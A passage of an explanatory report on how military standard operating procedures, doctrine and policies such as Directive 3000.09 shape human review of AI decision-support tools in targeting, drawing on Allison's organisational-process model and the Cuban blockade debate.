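# How Military Standard Operating Procedures Shape the Use of AI Decision-Support Tools

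## What decision-support tools, procedures and human-control policies are

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and analyse data and give people assessments, recommendations or ranked options, while formally leaving the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan operations. Many of these forces also have a human-control policy, a formal rule or public commitment that a person must judge, approve or be able to stop a use of force. Standard operating procedures (SOPs) are the written, repeatable steps that a unit follows for a recurring task, and unwritten habits grow up around them. These procedures and habits, together with the interests of the organisations involved, do much to determine what the promised human decision consists of when the unit uses the software.

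In an invented example, a drone films a warehouse on the edge of a town. Image-recognition software labels the trucks outside as military and adds the building to a queue of possible targets. An intelligence analyst opens the entry, compares it with intercepted calls and starts a file. A targeting officer presents the file at a meeting. One specialist picks a bomb, another estimates how many civilians it would hurt, and a lawyer reviews the result. A general then approves a list on which the warehouse is number 41. Software adds the mission to the next day's orders, and a pilot flies it. The general makes the final decision, but nearly everything the general knows about the warehouse comes from people and software earlier in the process.

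### What counts as an AI-DSS

The literature has no single agreed definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describe an AI-DSS by six functions, all of which it performs:

- Ingest: it takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, logistics data, even social media, and keeps one connected store of information up to date in something close to real time.
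- Generate: it draws from that store what a particular user needs. An officer who directs artillery would get the likely threats, a suggested order for engaging them and the units best able to do it.
- Enable: it lets users build their own displays and reports, and design or redesign their own workflows, for instance by running steps in parallel that used to run in sequence.
- Automate: it carries out steps that follow a decision. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, sends target information and fire orders to artillery units "upon human approval".
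- Share: it gives other authorised users access to the store, filtered by classification and need to know.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with older systems, such as the one the Army uses to control artillery, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

"Enable" directly affects procedure, although it sounds the most harmless of the six. A user who sets the legal check to run alongside the choice of weapon, instead of before it as it used to, has changed how the headquarters works, perhaps without anyone amending a document.

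The six functions fit large platforms better than small tools. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also counts narrow systems as decision support, including the face-matching service that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. This wider usage is more helpful for questions of human control, because a single false match can be enough to start a file on someone.

Commanders used computers to help them make decisions long before machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules and returns the same answer for the same input, so an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. A system that has learned patterns from large datasets is harder to check this way because people often cannot trace how the input led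 to the output.

An autonomous weapon, by the common definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use, is a weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once somebody has activated it. A decision-support system only gives advice, and a person takes the next step. Wood and colleagues distinguish the two because an objection to one does not always apply to the other. However, where software both proposes the target and sends the fire order, a single approval separates the two, so the distinction is only as meaningful as that approval. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution that the word "support" assumes the software helps the person deciding, and they point to many instances in which it seems to diminish that person's role.

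### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle begins with a commander's objectives, continues with finding, checking, approving and striking targets, and ends with assessing the result. The American cycle has six phases, and some of their steps can overlap. It appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations that combine several services. Allies differ in details. NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States does, and American forces reserve the right to follow their own doctrine in coalition targeting. The warehouse would pass through the following steps.

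**Objectives.** The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, issues guidance on priorities and on what forces may do to which targets. In the same guidance, the commander names anyone to whom they delegate the power to validate targets or approve the final list. The people responsible for these decisions are therefore known before any target is identified.

**Target development.** The intelligence directorate (J-2) studies the enemy's systems and builds an electronic folder of intelligence, operational and legal information on each candidate target. Targeting officers run much of this work. *Organizing Target Production at the ASCC Level*, Sorrell's article on theatre-level Army headquarters, describes these officers as overseeing the process, its systems and its working groups, and recommending targets for the joint lists. Software is used most heavily at this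 stage, to detect objects and combine information from different sources.

**Vetting.** The J-2 can ask the national intelligence agencies whether the warehouse matches its description in the folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this optional check for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily misidentify or that may have civilian as well as military uses. They advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the volume. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers.

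**Validation.** A board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it. The operations directorate (J-3) manages both lists, and the J-2 maintains a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. During execution, the staff should check again that a planned target serves the objective and is at the location recorded in its folder.

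**Weapon choice.** Specialists called weaponeers match the type and number of weapons to the part of the target that matters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can do this reliably and think it still needs experienced people. They see far more promise for AI in the next task, assigning aircraft to missions, which resembles parcel carriers' daily scheduling.

A **collateral damage estimate** predicts the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property. Trained and certified staff produce it using a set method. The civil-military operations directorate (J-9) advises on protecting civilians and protected sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the theatre's threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

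The staff judge advocate, the commander's lawyer, advises on the law and the rules of engagement and reviews both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces to them. Because legal review has no phase of its own in the targeting cycle, local procedure determines much of how it is done, including when the lawyer sees a file and how long they have to read it.

**Approval.** A coordination board normally reviews the draft list. Its chair is usually the deputy commander, the head of the J-3 or the commander of one service's forces. The joint force commander, or a delegate, then approves the list, approves it with changes or rejects it. The commander signs a prioritized list, and the warehouse is one entry on it.

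**Strike.** A unit receives its orders, plans the mission in detail, confirms the target and attacks.

During assessment, intelligence staff judge the damage to the target, and the J-3 judges how well the weapons worked. The staff also assess any harm to civilians and recommend whether to strike again.

The process for planned air strikes follows a 72-hour timetable, from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace this timetable to the Vietnam War and report that the Air Force reaffirmed it in 2024. Target development takes about 24 hours, the target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, and the orders go out about 12 hours before. In recent practice, staff have kept much of the list in spreadsheets and slides, in several copies that become inconsistent. If one officer moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's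 copy, aircraft may bomb a building already marked as protected. The slow manual process is therefore not a safe baseline, and a shared database could remove this kind of error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that once leaders see how fast the software moves information, they may underestimate how many people and how much time are still needed for judgement.

Staff use dynamic targeting for targets that turn up during the current day's operations and cannot wait three days. They find, fix, track, target, engage and assess each one in quick succession. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of intelligence but accept less detail about each target. When one aircraft can both identify and hit a target, they foresee "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". A military that promises human decisions must also keep that promise in dynamic targeting, with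 fewer people and less time.

### Policy, doctrine, SOP, routine

Four layers of guidance and practice bear on each of these steps, and it is easy to confuse them.

Policies are rules or promises made by political leaders and the most senior commanders. For example, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). This reserves the final decision for a human but does not specify what that person must look at before deciding.

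Doctrine is the force's general account of how to do a job. Besides the joint manual, the Department of the Army has *Army Targeting* (2023), which is built around four functions (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and makes targeting a command responsibility that key staff members share. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their doctrine authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

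An SOP applies doctrine to a particular unit by setting who opens the folder, the order in which the sections see it, the deadline and the form they use. Higher headquarters supply models. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attach a sample checklist to their instruction on target development, and the Department of the Army provides 26 sample slides for a targeting board, from the roll call and the weather to the commander's guidance. For AI tools, CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record errors and harms. Units that have not adopted such rules use their software according to habit.

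Routine is what the unit regularly does, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It may match the SOP exactly, or it may include a shortcut that every newcomer learns in the first week or a shared belief that a green icon means somebody has already checked.

Evidence is scarcer at the lower layers. Governments publish their policies and much of their doctrine, but they seldom publish a unit's SOPs, and outsiders can learn about its routines only from logs, testimony or someone who was in the room. An outsider who finds that a soldier's account differs from a general's promise can easily overlook the doctrine and SOPs in between, which may explain the difference.

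Armies have good reasons for SOPs. Targeting involves intelligence, operations, planning and legal staff, who can work on the same file at the same time only if they agree on its format and deadlines. The dangerous spreadsheet copies show what happens when they don't. Training also depends on standard steps. A Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide explains each phase of the joint cycle and the duties of each part of the staff, so that an officer can join an unfamiliar headquarters and know roughly what happens next. Staffs turn over, sometimes in the middle of a campaign, and anything only one officer knows is lost when that officer leaves. A fixed procedure also leaves a record. If the folder shows who checked the warehouse, when, and against what, a lawyer or investigator can later reconstruct the decision. However, staff can fill in the record without doing the work.

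### Telling an override from other departures

Suppose the headquarters that handled the warehouse has a written rule that an analyst must examine imagery less than 48 hours old for signs of civilians before a target goes to the validation board. Practice can differ from a rule like this in four ways.

A **breach** is a regular practice that departs from a rule in force. On most nights, for example, the analysts send targets to the board with week-old pictures because fresh ones arrive too late for its six o'clock meeting, even though the rule requiring fresh pictures still applies.

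**Nominal compliance** means following the wording of a rule without fulfilling its purpose. For example, analysts who are required to check a fresh image for civilians might open it, tick the box and close it within seconds. The log would show that they complied, even though nobody had done the check.

A **gap** is a matter the rule does not cover, so procedure decides it. The 48-hour rule does not specify the confidence score at which the software adds a building to the analysts' queue. The supplier set it at 60 per cent and nobody has changed it since, so that setting determines whether the analysts get thirty buildings a night or three hundred. This may matter more to the people in the warehouse than any breach. But the remedy is to write a rule, since there was none for the routine to undermine.

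An **authorised change** is a departure that leaders with the proper authority ordered or allowed. For example, before an offensive, the commander who issued the rule might sign an order accepting week-old imagery for a fortnight. The analysts then do the same thing as in the breach, but the signed order authorises it and moves the responsibility to the commander.

An **override** is a breach or nominal compliance that results from routine or organisational interest rather than from a single mistake or an order. Organisational interest here means what a unit, service, office or supplier stands to gain or lose in budget, autonomy, standing or careers. Gaps and authorised changes are not overrides, even when their results are bad.

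Calling a case an override requires the text of the rule in force at the time. For example, staff who send a target forward without vetting have not violated American joint doctrine, because vetting is optional unless the commander asks for it. Calling it an override also requires evidence that the practice was regular, such as timestamps, shift records or accounts from several witnesses who worked separately, because a single strike could be a mistake. It is harder to rule out that the practice was authorized. Waivers and rules of engagement are often secret, so an order may exist even if none was published, and under the "exceptional circumstances" clause, doctrine itself may allow a commander to depart from it.

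Evidence that the practice survived a change of staff or a written reminder, or that newcomers learned it from colleagues rather than the manual, can help establish its cause. A unit may plausibly have an interest in the practice if its reputation rests on the number of targets it produces and no one counts the ones it turns down, but this doesn't show that the interest motivated the practice.

Nominal compliance is the hardest to establish because the paperwork is in order. A quick approval proves little by itself, because the reviewer may have studied the folder the day before. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, since careful work at the earlier steps would produce one. Better evidence would be what the reviewer could see on the screen, whether they had the time and standing to refuse, and whether reviewers catch errors planted in the queue to test them.

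Tolerated shortcuts fall on the border between breaches and authorised changes. Suppose a colonel knows about the week-old pictures and says nothing. If the colonel has the power to waive the rule, and the evidence shows that the colonel knowingly accepted the practice, the case is closer to an authorised change. If the rule belongs to the theatre commander, the colonel cannot waive it by keeping quiet, and the practice is still a breach.

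## What the written policies require and what they leave to procedure

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on human control over weapons that can act on their own. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It applies to the whole department, including the services and the combatant commands that run operations, but to no other agency. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't cover the CIA, although that agency has been heavily involved in drone strikes overseas.

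The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clear up an ambiguity that dates from 2012. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which may be one reason the drafters kept it.

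The requirement applies to the design of the systems, which "will be designed to allow" such judgement. A weapon with a clear display and a working reject button could meet it even if its operators approved everything they saw. Other paragraphs deal more directly with conduct. People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement, and they must write the tactics, techniques and procedures for each system. Combatant commanders must use the system consistently with those procedures. The directive does not itself require a second person to check before firing, but if a weapon's written procedure does, a unit that skips the check also departs from the directive.

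The strictest control applies to autonomous weapons. With some exceptions, mostly for defensive weapons, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the review.

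### Whether the directive reaches decision support

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover AI-DSS, because it governs weapon systems and an AI-DSS does not fire anything. They think such tools have escaped scrutiny because people presume that software which only informs a decision leaves human judgement intact. They reject this presumption because the software has already structured the choice by the time an officer sees a ranked list, and an officer under time pressure will struggle to verify the list.

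They propose amending the directive. The department would name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The department would keep readable records of the system's reasoning and give the software the kind of legal review that new weapons receive.

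The directive's text largely supports their claim about scope. Its list of exclusions ends with "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to describe a program that runs on headquarters servers and passes its results to analysts, like the one that queued the warehouse. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for prioritising selected targets, as long as an operator decides what to engage. Decision-support tools also do these things. The directive therefore covers an armed drone that highlights trucks for its operator, but probably not software that highlights the same trucks on a headquarters screen.

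The result depends on what counts as part of a "weapon system". The directive leaves that term to the department's general dictionary, which defines it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services that make them self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that this equipment includes a platform that sends fire orders straight to artillery, as Maven does after approval, but the directive does not settle the point.

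Classifying the platform as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would add requirements for testing, training, legal review and a readily understandable interface. These are worth having, but the platform would not need senior review, and the standard for human involvement would still be "appropriate levels of human judgment". The IAPS proposal for review at every stage addresses the problem more directly, although unless someone defined "carefully", its meaning would be left to local procedure.

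President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to complete it and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have been reported by December 2026. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though the department may have replaced it without publicity. Trump's instruction refers to "AI systems" in general, which leaves room to include decision support. He asked that these systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but the instruction does not mention human judgement.

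Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would instead require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which moves the duty from the design of the machine to the behaviour of its users. Covered systems would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic. Yet according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not detail what that judgement would look like. The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Liang thought the Senate language faced an uncertain path, and the committee draft is not in force.

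### The AI principles and the memorandum of January 2026

Under the department's five AI ethical principles, set out in a February 2020 memorandum, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to the department's AI capabilities in general, including AI-DSS. Under the first principle, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. Traceability means that relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. Governability means that they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify what an analyst should do with a recommended target.

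The principles are also more binding for some uses of AI than for others. Directive 3000.09 makes them mandatory for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but for software outside a weapon system they rest on memoranda. A further memorandum in 2021 set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon applies them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, describes the 2021 document as a memo and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A project team that neglects a tenet goes against its leaders' wishes but does not necessarily break a rule.

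Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The actions Hegseth requires concern adoption. For example, commands must appoint a lead for AI integration, and the latest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release. Speed of deployment is among the measures of success. The public text sets no step at which a person must review a target, but a classified annex may contain one.

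Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate covers data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and other policies that slow down fielding. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers, but his memorandum deals with responsible AI under a separate heading. There he bars models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models free of supplier policies that may limit lawful military use. He does not revoke the five older principles in that section, though he orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

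Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it. If the board waived a required test, a unit that skipped that test would be acting under an authorised change.

Targeting doctrine has also changed, but less openly. The military updated its joint targeting manual in September 2024 and April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the newest that the public can readily obtain. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter in the latest edition on the future of targeting. Its drafters look ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrast them with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. This forecast does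 not by itself permit any unit to work that way today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The drafters also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, which the manual does not contain.

### The international texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of commitments, not legally binding, that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. It covers AI-DSS because the State Department's explanation of "military AI capabilities" includes decision support. Endorsing states pledge to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also pledge to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice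 more than its accuracy warrants. The training pledge addresses the reviewer's state of mind more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but each state decides what training is enough. Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor NSPM-11 mentions the declaration.

A United Nations group of governmental experts has been negotiating elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft its chair circulated in May 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It describes these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Software that proposes a target and waits for approval falls outside that description. The draft is not binding, and its wording may not be final, since the group was due to report to the convention's review conference in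 November 2026.

### What is left to the SOP

None of these public texts sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, lists what a reviewer must look at, limits how many targets one person may approve, or assigns anyone to record a refusal. A unit must settle these matters to run a targeting process, and it does so in its SOP or, where the SOP doesn't cover them, through habit and software settings.

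The meeting schedule usually determines how long each target is reviewed. Suppose the board that considers the warehouse meets for an hour with eighty targets on its list. Each target gets 45 seconds on average, although nobody chose that as the right length for a decision about a strike. An SOP could set a minimum time per target, or it could let the board consider undisputed targets as a block and spend the hour on, say, five that someone has questioned. The second arrangement may produce better decisions on those five, but the board would then rely on whoever raises questions before the meeting to identify the targets that need discussion.

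The directive's rules for weapon interfaces require feedback on the system's status, but they do not guarantee that operators will see the evidence about the target. In a headquarters, the form or slide template determines what evidence the reviewer sees. If the template has space for only one image and a confidence score, the general sees only those, and learns that the image is a week old only if the template includes a date. With a short SOP instruction to show the newest image, its date and any contrary intelligence, approval would mean that the general had been shown this evidence.

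The number of targets each person handles depends on staffing, how far the commander delegates approval, and the software's threshold setting. An SOP can cap that number or require a second reviewer when it passes a set level.

Approving a target produces a signed list and then an order, but a rejected target may drop out of the queue without a record. A good SOP would specify who records the refusal, require a reason and keep the entry attached to the target's file. Otherwise, the same target could reappear the next night with a slightly higher score, and a different analyst would not know that a colleague had rejected it. Investigators also could not calculate how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

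These gaps limit what anyone can later call an override. An officer who approves a target in twenty seconds has not clearly broken Directive 3000.09, even if it applies, because nobody has said how much judgement is "appropriate". Nominal compliance is hardly easier to prove, since the rule's purpose must be definite enough to show that the officer defeated it. A local SOP with a five-minute minimum would provide a rule to measure the officer against. Outsiders can therefore prove a departure most easily in the units that write the most detailed procedures, and a unit with no written standard may look compliant by comparison.

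### The duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict covers some of what the policies leave open. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They must also warn civilians when an attack may affect them, unless circumstances prevent it. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. US rules on civilian harm mitigation (CHM) put that duty in more practical terms.

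This duty is broader than Directive 3000.09 in two respects. It applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon system. It also covers people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it can apply to staff far below the general who signs. An officer who has doubts about the warehouse and can get a fresh image cannot rely on the software's label alone.

The duty to do what is feasible does not supply the missing numbers. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable given the military and other circumstances at the time. Twenty seconds may be all the time available to check a missile launcher that is about to move, but it would be hard to defend for a building that has been on a list for three days. Procedure also affects what appears feasible. A commander might argue that the board had only 45 seconds per target, and an investigator could reply that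 headquarters set the timetable and could have allowed more. The law supports that reply, but it does not specify in advance who should check what.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy argues that lawyers picture the person who decides as rational, objective and in control of the technology, while in practice the software influences how that person classifies what they see. She gives the example of a system that tracks how people walk to spot threats. It may flag a disabled civilian as a threat if their gait does not appear in the training data, and nobody notices the mistake if the result matches what the operator already expected. Greipl thinks time restrictions and other rules that force people to engage critically with the output may help but are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions enter at every stage from investment and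 design to use. A minimum review time would not help much if the reviewer spent it looking at the same misleading label.

### Supplier terms as a formal limit

Companies that provide AI models often attach usage policies to them, and a contract can make those policies binding on a military customer. Such terms can cover AI-DSS even where the directive does not, because they apply to the model in any product that contains it. Hegseth moved to remove these terms in his January memorandum, which gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, a supplier's terms forbid only what the law already forbids.

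The change led to an open dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in February and March 2026. Liang writes that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Claude is reportedly integrated into the Maven Smart System. Yet neither safeguard, as Liang describes them, would have stopped staff from using Claude to recommend a target that a person then approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the definitions in Directive 3000.09 came up in the dispute. The weapons part of the dispute was therefore over roughly the same line that the directive already draws, and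 most decision support falls on the permitted side of it.

NSPM-11 then made the government's position presidential policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which a mission depends. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit, but the reading fits the rest of the memorandum.

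### What the documents are evidence of

A policy text is good evidence of the rule in force on a given date, unless a waiver, classified annex or unpublished edition has changed it. It is poor evidence of what people do in practice. For example, the statement that a human is always in the loop shows only what the Pentagon's policy is, or what an official believes it to be.

The GAO review published on 14 October 2026 gives limited evidence of how the policies are put into practice. GAO staff surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project, from among more than 300 such projects at the Pentagon. As KJZZ reported, most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six tenets of 2021. But four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The answers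 came from developers, and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey shows little about how a headquarters uses a finished tool. Officials also told the GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help. The Pentagon division that manages education on the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts as of February 2026.

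## Theories of why routines persist against orders

An order to check targets more carefully has no effect until the people who handle the files start working differently. Political scientists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why this might not happen. Most of them wrote before machine learning, about navies, schools and space shuttles, so any implications for AI-DSS are inferences from their premises.

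### Leaders choose from what routines supply

The best-known theory comes from Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper he later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Allison objected to the habit of explaining whatever a government does as the choice of a single rational actor. His alternative, the organisational-process model or "Model II", has four premises:

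- A government is a set of loosely allied organisations, and each handles its own narrow range of problems with some independence.
- Hundreds of people can act together reliably only by following SOPs. In Allison's comparison, football players run a play they have rehearsed and do not each do what they think the moment needs.
- Organisations combine SOPs into "programs" for complex actions such as fighting an enemy unit. They have few of these and cannot change one much in the middle of a crisis.
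- Leaders can choose among programs and combine them, but they cannot direct the details.

An organisation will therefore do tomorrow roughly what it did today. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers, yet the Navy at Pearl Harbor did the same things that day as the day before. Extra resources also tend to go into existing work. In 1940 General Marshall asked for a branch to evaluate intelligence. Army intelligence got more staff, but most of them joined its existing espionage programme.

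Allison's account of the 1962 missile crisis shows how a staff estimate can remove an option. Most of President Kennedy's advisers at first liked the idea of a small "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with Castro, proposed a much larger attack of about 500 sorties. Its planners had ruled out the small strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". Kennedy had already chosen a blockade when civilian experts worked out, in the second week, that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days.

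If Allison is right, a headquarters that acquires an AI-DSS will fit it into the existing timetable. The software may add two hundred buildings to the queue, but staff will present them to the same six o'clock board in the same slide format. A new policy that demands "judgement" will produce more of whatever review the staff already know how to do.

E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* applies similar reasoning to Army and Marine Corps planning. Planners list in advance the "decision points" at which they expect the commander to choose, and match possible events to courses of action in a spreadsheet. If software reports that one of those events has happened, the commander picks from options the staff wrote before the operation began.

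### The dispute over the Cuban blockade

Allison's boldest claim was that the US Navy ran the blockade by its own procedures, against President Kennedy's order. On 23 October 1962 the British ambassador suggested intercepting Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to decide. According to published accounts, Kennedy agreed and told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to move the line despite the Navy's protests.

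Allison doubted that the ships had moved. The first boarding took place on the morning of 26 October, 180 miles northeast of Nassau, after the Navy had trailed the freighter overnight. He calculated from the time and place that the destroyer must have started from the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He also noticed that a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, reached Havana that day, too early to have been the tanker that the Navy officially hailed first. He inferred that the Navy's resistance had forced Kennedy to let one or more ships through, but called this reconstruction "somewhat speculative".

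The claim that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy depends on where the blockade line began. Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), a critical review of Allison's book, describes an order to move the blockade in from 800 miles to 500. If those figures are right, destroyers on a 500-mile arc were where Kennedy wanted them. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the Navy's own report, describes Soviet merchant ships still stopping at "the 500-mile line" on 31 October. This is consistent with the Navy obeying the order as Krasner describes it, but it doesn't settle whether Kennedy ever asked for a shorter distance. Dan Caldwell also disputed the claim of disobedience in a 1978 research note, using Navy records that Allison did not have.

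There are also simpler explanations for the tanker's passage. A declassified log at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows ships at only nine of the twelve blockade stations at one point, so a vessel might have slipped through a gap. Krasner adds that the first Soviet ship to reach the line passed on Kennedy's direct orders, which would make its passage an authorised change.

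Allison also describes an argument in which McNamara asked the chief of naval operations, Admiral George Anderson, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions. Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations and shouted that it was all in there. They were fighting over who would set the details, but nobody in the story disobeys an order. The blockade is a weak example of a routine overriding an order, because the breach is inferred from ships' positions without the text of the order.

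The Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines is a closer parallel to targeting software. Krasner wrote that the Navy was forcing submarines to surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know it had made contact. In recordings of White House meetings that later became public, McNamara explains the signalling procedure to Kennedy on 24 October. Kennedy knew the procedure but could not supervise each use of it. A general who approves the settings of an AI-DSS is in much the same position.

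### Objections to Allison's model

Krasner's main objection was that presidents control far more than Allison acknowledged. They appoint department heads, control access to themselves and influence every budget. When they pay attention to an issue, they can make officials produce new options. Krasner pointed to Nixon's visit to China as a change that no theory of small adjustments could explain. He also thought Allison's theory was dangerous because it gave leaders an excuse for their failures.

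Allison blamed a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba largely on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly the plane. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. Analysts who blame a slow or careless target review on "bureaucracy" should likewise separate out the effects of other causes.

But Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing on how organisations carry out decisions. Kennedy gave the missile crisis nearly all his time and still had trouble controlling events at sea. *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) supports a similar division. It found that presidents were most powerful in setting the agenda, choosing among options and handling crises, while bureaucratic politics best explained the behaviour of mid-level careerists and the development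 of options. Most target review is mid-level work. A defence secretary can insist on one reform and probably get it, but cannot watch an analyst open the file on the warehouse. Krasner's point about excuses still applies to leaders who could have asked for the review times and never did.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, challenged the assumption in Allison's model that simple rules lead to simple, predictable behaviour. Their counterexamples include chess, where a few rules allow more games than anyone could ever play.

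Another of their examples concerns learning. An administrator can try option *x*, which works with probability *p*, or option *y*, which works with a lower probability *q*. After a success, the administrator becomes more inclined to use that option again, and after a failure less so. Someone who simply wanted the best results would settle on *x*. Under this learning rule, the administrator keeps switching and in the long run uses *x* for only this share of the time:

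(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]

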